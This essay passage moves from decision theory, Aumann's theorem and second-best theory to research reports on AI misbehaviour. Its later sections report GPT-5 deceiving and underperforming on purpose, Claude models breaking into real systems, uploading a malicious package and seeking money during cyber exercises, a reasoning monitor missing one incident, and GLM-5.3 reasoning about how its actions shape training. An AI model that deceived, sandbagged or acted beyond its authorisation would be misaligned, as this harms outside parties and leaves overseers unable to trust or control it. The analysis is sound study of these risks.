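A superintelligence that started with a bad decision theory might rewrite itself to use a better one. If so, it might not matter which theory its designers chose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) tests this idea on an agent that uses causal decision theory and knows someone is about to copy it and make the two copies play the prisoner's dilemma once.

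With Hofstadter's payoffs, the copies will get 1 each if the agent leaves itself alone. If the agent rewrites itself before it is copied, so that it cooperates with its copy, both copies will inherit the change and get 3 each. The rewrite causes both copies to cooperate, so a causal agent approves of it. But if the agent misses this opportunity and each copy later has its own chance to rewrite itself, neither can cause the other to cooperate, so neither makes the change and both defect.

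The agent therefore does not adopt functional decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the program that a causal agent would write to replace itself. This successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor bases her prediction on the new program, but takes both if she bases it on the original agent's code.

This leaves the successor open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has read an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can still rewrite itself so that it would never pay, and the researcher could predict this from the original code and not release the virus. But a causal agent thinks that rewriting itself cannot affect a prediction based on code the researcher already has. If it expects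 the virus to come anyway, it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million, so it might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

An agent judges a new decision theory by the one it already has, much as it may judge a new goal by its present goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent with the correct theory to choose to keep it, and they think it counts against causal decision theory that agents who follow it would sometimes choose to replace it. Some causal decision theorists reply that it can be rational to make yourself behave irrationally later, if others will reward you for it.

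A parody supports this reply. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a predictor who rewards only agents that always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent with any of the three theories would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically if it had the chance in time, but nobody would conclude that this is the correct way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is unfair because it rewards agents for how they decide. In a fair problem, the result depends only on what the agent does, and they know of no fair problem in which their theory does worse than a rival. But they have not yet defined fairness precisely, and a causal decision theorist need not accept that fair problems are the right test.

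### Where the three theories agree

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories recommend the same act whenever an agent's act causes everything correlated with it. For example, suppose the second player will see the first player's move and copy it. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1 under all three theories, so the first player cooperates. If the second player decides by tossing a coin instead, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so the first player defects.

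The decision theories also give the same answer for an agent that can rewrite itself before someone copies it. An evidential or functional agent would cooperate with its copy anyway, and a causal agent would rewrite itself to do so if the gain outweighed any loss from the change. The theories give different answers for equals that play only once, cannot make binding agreements, and reason alike without causing each other's choices. In that case, knowing only that both machines are perfectly rational is not enough to predict what they would do.

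### Aumann's agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a result about rational agents' beliefs that holds whichever of these decision theories they follow. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) showed that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

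To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for an event is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Let P be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private information divides P into parts, and her probability for the event would be q₁ in every part. The event's probability across P is therefore also q₁. By the same reasoning about Ben, it is q₂. Ann and Ben have the same prior, so the event has only one probability across P, and q₁ = q₂.

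Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree. In Aumann's example, someone draws the 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann knows only that it is a 1 or a 2, so her probability is 1/2. Ben knows only that it is not the 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still disagree. Ben cannot be sure that Ann knows his probability, because as far as he knows the card might be the 3. Ann would then know only that it was a 3 or a 4, and could not tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

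They reach agreement if they talk. When Ben announces 1/3, everyone can rule out the 4. Ann then announces that her probability is still 1/2. If the card had been the 3, hers would now be 0, so Ben can rule out the 3 as well, and his probability rises to 1/2.

Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework was in place. Most of the dispute is about its premises, not all of which follow from perfect rationality. One premise is that the two people start with the same prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but the axioms of expected utility theory do not require their probabilities to match. Two AIXI agents built on different universal machines start with different priors, and an agent with a dogmatic prior might never gather the evidence that would change its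 mind.

Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities, which might be evidence against Harsanyi's view. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Two perfectly rational machines would not make such errors, but they could still disagree for this reason unless each knew that the other did not make them.

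They would also have to trust each other's reports. A machine that wants to turn all the available steel into paperclips might lie about where the steel is to a machine that wants it for thumbtacks. Even if they told each other the truth and agreed on the probability of every event, they would still want the same steel for different purposes.

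## Whether real systems behave as ideal agents would

Aumann's theorem assumes people who update their beliefs perfectly, and most theorems about ideal agents make equally strict assumptions. Every real machine will fall short of them. Defenders of derived claims often reply that a superintelligence would come very close and so behave in nearly the same way. This reasoning works for a surveyor measuring a slightly crooked field, but economists have known since the 1950s that it can fail in other cases.

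### The theory of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out their general theory of second best in a 1956 article, whose history Gradoz (2025) traces in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. According to the theory, if one of the conditions that would together produce the best possible result cannot hold, satisfying all the others may no longer be the best option. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, removing one violation may not improve the result, and it may even help to add another.

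For example, economists usually object to monopolies because they produce too little and charge too much. Suppose a monopoly makes paint and pours its waste into a town's river. Breaking it up would bring the economy closer to the ideal in one respect, but the new companies would together make more paint and more waste. If nobody can stop the pollution, the town may be better off with the monopoly.

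The same thing can happen to one person. A man who always leaves home ten minutes late sets his watch ten minutes fast and arrives on time. A perfectly organised man would have an accurate watch and leave on time. If someone corrects the first man's watch but not his habit, he has one fault instead of two but now arrives late.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it to many other subjects, including the choice of abstract moral and political principles. But *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The theorem also shows only that correcting a fault is not guaranteed to help, not how often it does harm.

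### Becoming less irrational

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2018) that it is worth being less irrational even if nobody can be perfectly rational, because less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. These probabilities add up to 120%, so they are inconsistent. One common way to score them is to take the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), square it and add up the results. Lower scores are better:

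| Chance of rain | Chance of no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving both numbers towards 50% improves the forecast whatever the weather does, and making half the correction brings part of the benefit. But the forecaster could also become consistent by switching to 90% for rain and 10% for no rain, and would then do much worse on a dry day. So the benefit of approaching the ideal depends on how an agent does it. Staffel quantifies this benefit with measures of distance from the ideal that track the advantages of being more rational.

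Copying one feature of an ideal agent can also backfire. *Settling the Unsettled* points out, in discussing Staffel's book, that an agent with perfectly consistent probabilities is certain of every logical truth, whereas most people would reasonably give an unproven theorem a probability of about 50%. A mathematician who imitated this certainty by settling on an answer, one way or the other, to every open conjecture would be less accurate than one who stayed unsure.

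Staffel's conclusion is compatible with the theory of the second best, because beliefs can generally improve as they approach the ideal even though some individual corrections make things worse. But claims derived from ideal rationality are about behaviour, and an agent whose beliefs are only slightly wrong can behave very differently from an ideal one.

### Refusing free information

The arguments about power and off switches both drew on Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off. The theorem can fail for an agent that handles information badly.

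Suppose a machine must choose between a safe act that pays 60 and a risky act that is equally likely to pay 100 or 0. The risky act pays 50 on average, so the machine chooses the safe one. Someone then offers it a free signal that reveals what the risky act would pay. An ideal agent looks at the signal, takes the risky act if it would pay 100, and takes the safe act otherwise. Its expected payoff is then (½ × 100) + (½ × 60) = 80.

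A less capable machine misreads the signal with probability q but always trusts its reading. If the risky act would pay 100, this machine gets 100 when it reads correctly and 60 when it doesn't. If the risky act would pay 0, it gets 60 when it reads correctly and 0 when it doesn't. On average it gets:

½ × [100(1 − q) + 60q] + ½ × [60(1 − q) + 0q] = 80 − 50q

A machine that misreads one signal in ten gets 75, so a small fault makes little difference. When the misreading rate q is 0.4, it gets 60, the same as if it had never looked at the signal. Above 0.4, it does better by refusing to look, which an ideal agent never has a reason to do when information is free.

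The overconfident machine loses because it misreads signals and trusts its readings. A machine that misread signals but knew its own error rate would ignore its readings whenever they were too unreliable, so it would never get less than 60. Refusing information compensates for the overconfident machine's faults, much as setting a watch fast compensates for a habit of leaving late. Extra money or computing power could likewise harm a machine that used it badly, even though an ideal agent could always leave it unused.

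Two machines can also perform almost equally well and behave very differently. Suppose they have error rates of 39% and 41%, and each takes its own rate into account. The first uses the signal and gets 60.5 on average, while the second ignores it and gets 60. But the first takes the risky act half the time and the second never does. Leike and Hutter's agent that looks up AIXI's first actions in a table is another example.

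### Whether training removes the faults

A defender can reply that training, competition and self-correction will remove such faults before a machine becomes superintelligent. One version appeals to the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes. The reply is plausible for many faults, but it depends on several further assumptions.

A fault shows up in developers' scores only if it lowers performance in the situations they test. If the overconfident machine cuts its error rate from 10% to 5%, it gains 2.5 points per decision. If such a decision comes up once in a thousand tasks, the gain averages 0.0025 points per task, which random variation could easily hide.

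For training to reach the ideal, small improvements also have to lead there. Suppose the overconfident machine starts with an error rate of 50% and gets 55. Training could quickly raise this to 60 by teaching it to refuse the signal. Reading slightly better would then bring no benefit. With an error rate of 45%, the machine would get only 57.5 by using the signal, so it would go on refusing it. It could get 80 by learning to read perfectly, but no small step in that direction would improve its result.

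Training also favours high scores, whether or not they come from good reasoning. If graders prefer confident answers, a machine may learn to be more confident than its evidence justifies. Competition doesn't guarantee an ideal agent either, because a company can succeed with a machine that is better than its rivals' but far from ideal. Self-correction requires a machine to detect its mistakes, and one that interprets evidence badly may also misinterpret evidence of its own errors.

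These assumptions are most plausible for common tasks with clear results, such as writing software that has to pass tests. They are least plausible for rare decisions, such as whether to resist a permanent shutdown. Many of the claims derived from ideal rationality are about decisions of this kind.

### How consistent current models are

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a single utility function. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that value systems emerge in models as they improve.

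This result is not trivial in the way that Shah's construction is, because the utilities attach to outcomes that the researchers describe rather than to whole histories. Suppose a test asks about every pair of ten outcomes, which makes 45 questions. Answering by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million tries, so consistent answers need an explanation.

But a model could give consistent answers without pursuing what it ranks highly. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and people's preferences are fairly consistent, so a model might answer consistently because it imitates them well. A test that requires an answer to every question also can't distinguish a preference from a preference gap like those of Thornley's agent. And choosing between two short descriptions is much easier than working towards one outcome for several days.

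*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested eight models on 119 positions, found more inconsistency. On average, a model's answers disagreed 13% of the time when it was asked again, while answers from different models disagreed 22% of the time. The rate of self-disagreement was only 5% for Claude Opus 5 but 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The wording of the questions does not seem to explain all of this inconsistency. When the researchers rephrased all 18 items of one questionnaire and gave them to each model ten times, the average scores hardly changed (r = 0.99). These models have stable tendencies, but their individual answers vary more than a single fixed ranking would suggest.

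Asking each question only once can hide this kind of variation. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly, and its mistakes are independent. It will score about 95% on a single try, but about 60% if a question counts only when the model gets it right ten times in a row.

Small lapses matter more in long tasks. A machine that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake, if its mistakes are independent. It can still succeed if it notices its mistakes and can undo them.

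Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because they behave unpredictably. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

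The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the result. When Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter answers to the same science question, the longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors overall, but as size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models got better at identifying the right goal faster than they got better at pursuing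 it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for the models they tested, all of which newer models have since overtaken. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can be higher in a more reliable model. For example, if a small model has a bias² of 30 and a variance of 20, and a large one has 3 and 7, error-incoherence is 40% for the small model and 70% for the large one, even though the large model has lower bias² and variance.

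Inconsistent answers also don't imply inconsistent goals. A student who guesses on the hardest exam questions would guess differently on another day but still want to pass. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their study was also limited to tasks with clear right answers. They would expect a very capable model trained on a badly chosen objective to err mainly by pursuing that objective consistently.

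They also argue that very few of the possible systems that change over time act as optimisers of a fixed objective, so turning a model into one should take considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions to predict power-seeking, because developers do not choose systems at random. They also put much effort into training models to achieve things.

The study provides some support for self-correction. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. For the large model in the example above, averaging seven answers would reduce variance from 7 to 1 and error-incoherence from 70% to 25%. But averaging leaves bias unchanged, and a machine acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

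### Goal pursuit and other explanations

A derived claim predicts that an agent will do something because it serves the agent's goals. A model may do the same thing for other reasons, and researchers can sometimes tell which by changing the situation:

| Possible explanation | Change that should make the behaviour less common |
|---|---|
| The behaviour serves the model's goal | Make the behaviour useless for that goal |
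| The instructions were ambiguous | State clearly what the model may do |
| The model misunderstood its situation | Give it better evidence |
| It was imitating stories about AI | Remove details that resemble those stories |
| It expected a high score | Change what the test seems to reward |

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in one test, GPT-5 behaved deceptively 3.4% of the time, and 21% of the time when the researchers worded its goal more strongly. The model also sometimes performed badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal.

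The argument for instrumental goals predicts this result, since an agent that cares more about a goal has more reason to protect its ability to achieve it. But the goal came from the instructions, and a model told that nothing else matters may take that as permission to deceive. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the goal or obeying the instructions, or what it would do without such an instruction.

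### Cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts did not specify which systems the exercise covered. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

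The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and entered a real company's database. During the incident, it looked for money to pay for something it needed. That search closely resembles Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot would rob banks, though the model had a narrower aim and did not try to accumulate money for later use.

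Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its behaviour, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Mistaking real systems for a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour.

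Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so ambiguous instructions probably explain much of its behaviour. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

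Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks they involved recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

An ideally rational agent would not interpret evidence according to what was convenient. In Mythos 5's position, one that cared about not harming real people would have stopped much sooner, and one that cared only about the task would have understood that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 did neither, so an analysis of ideal agents misses part of what made it dangerous. Its biased reading of the evidence also weakens the claim that capable machines will correct themselves. Anthropic found that a monitor that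 read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

The misconfiguration does not explain every such incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

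These incidents are good evidence that models can take harmful steps to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they seek power in general. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight in the four incidents it assessed in September. The behaviour also varies between models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced the bias, but it is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

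### Models that reason about their training

There is less evidence that current models protect their goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, by Højmark and Newman (2026) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes transcripts from standard tests in which the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a harmful action now could make similar actions more likely later. Nothing in the tests mentioned training, and nobody had prompted the model to reason about it.

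An agent needs this kind of foresight to protect its goals from training. A model with bad goals could use it to behave well until training ended and then pursue those goals. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, so the examples do not show a model resisting its developers. They show that such reasoning happens, but not that it is common or that it determines what the model does.

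Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards, so it may not have begun as an attempt to protect anything. OpenAI has observed similar reasoning in its own models, which it calls "metagaming". A model may recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. If it then obeys, the cause is its mistake about the test, and not necessarily a desire for anything dangerous. OpenAI found that such reasoning could make it hard to tell whether a model believed it was in training.

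A model with no bad goals and one that hides them well could produce similar test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. Three METR researchers examined this argument using only the company's internal report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for reassurance would not apply to a superintelligence, which by definition would lack most of those limits.
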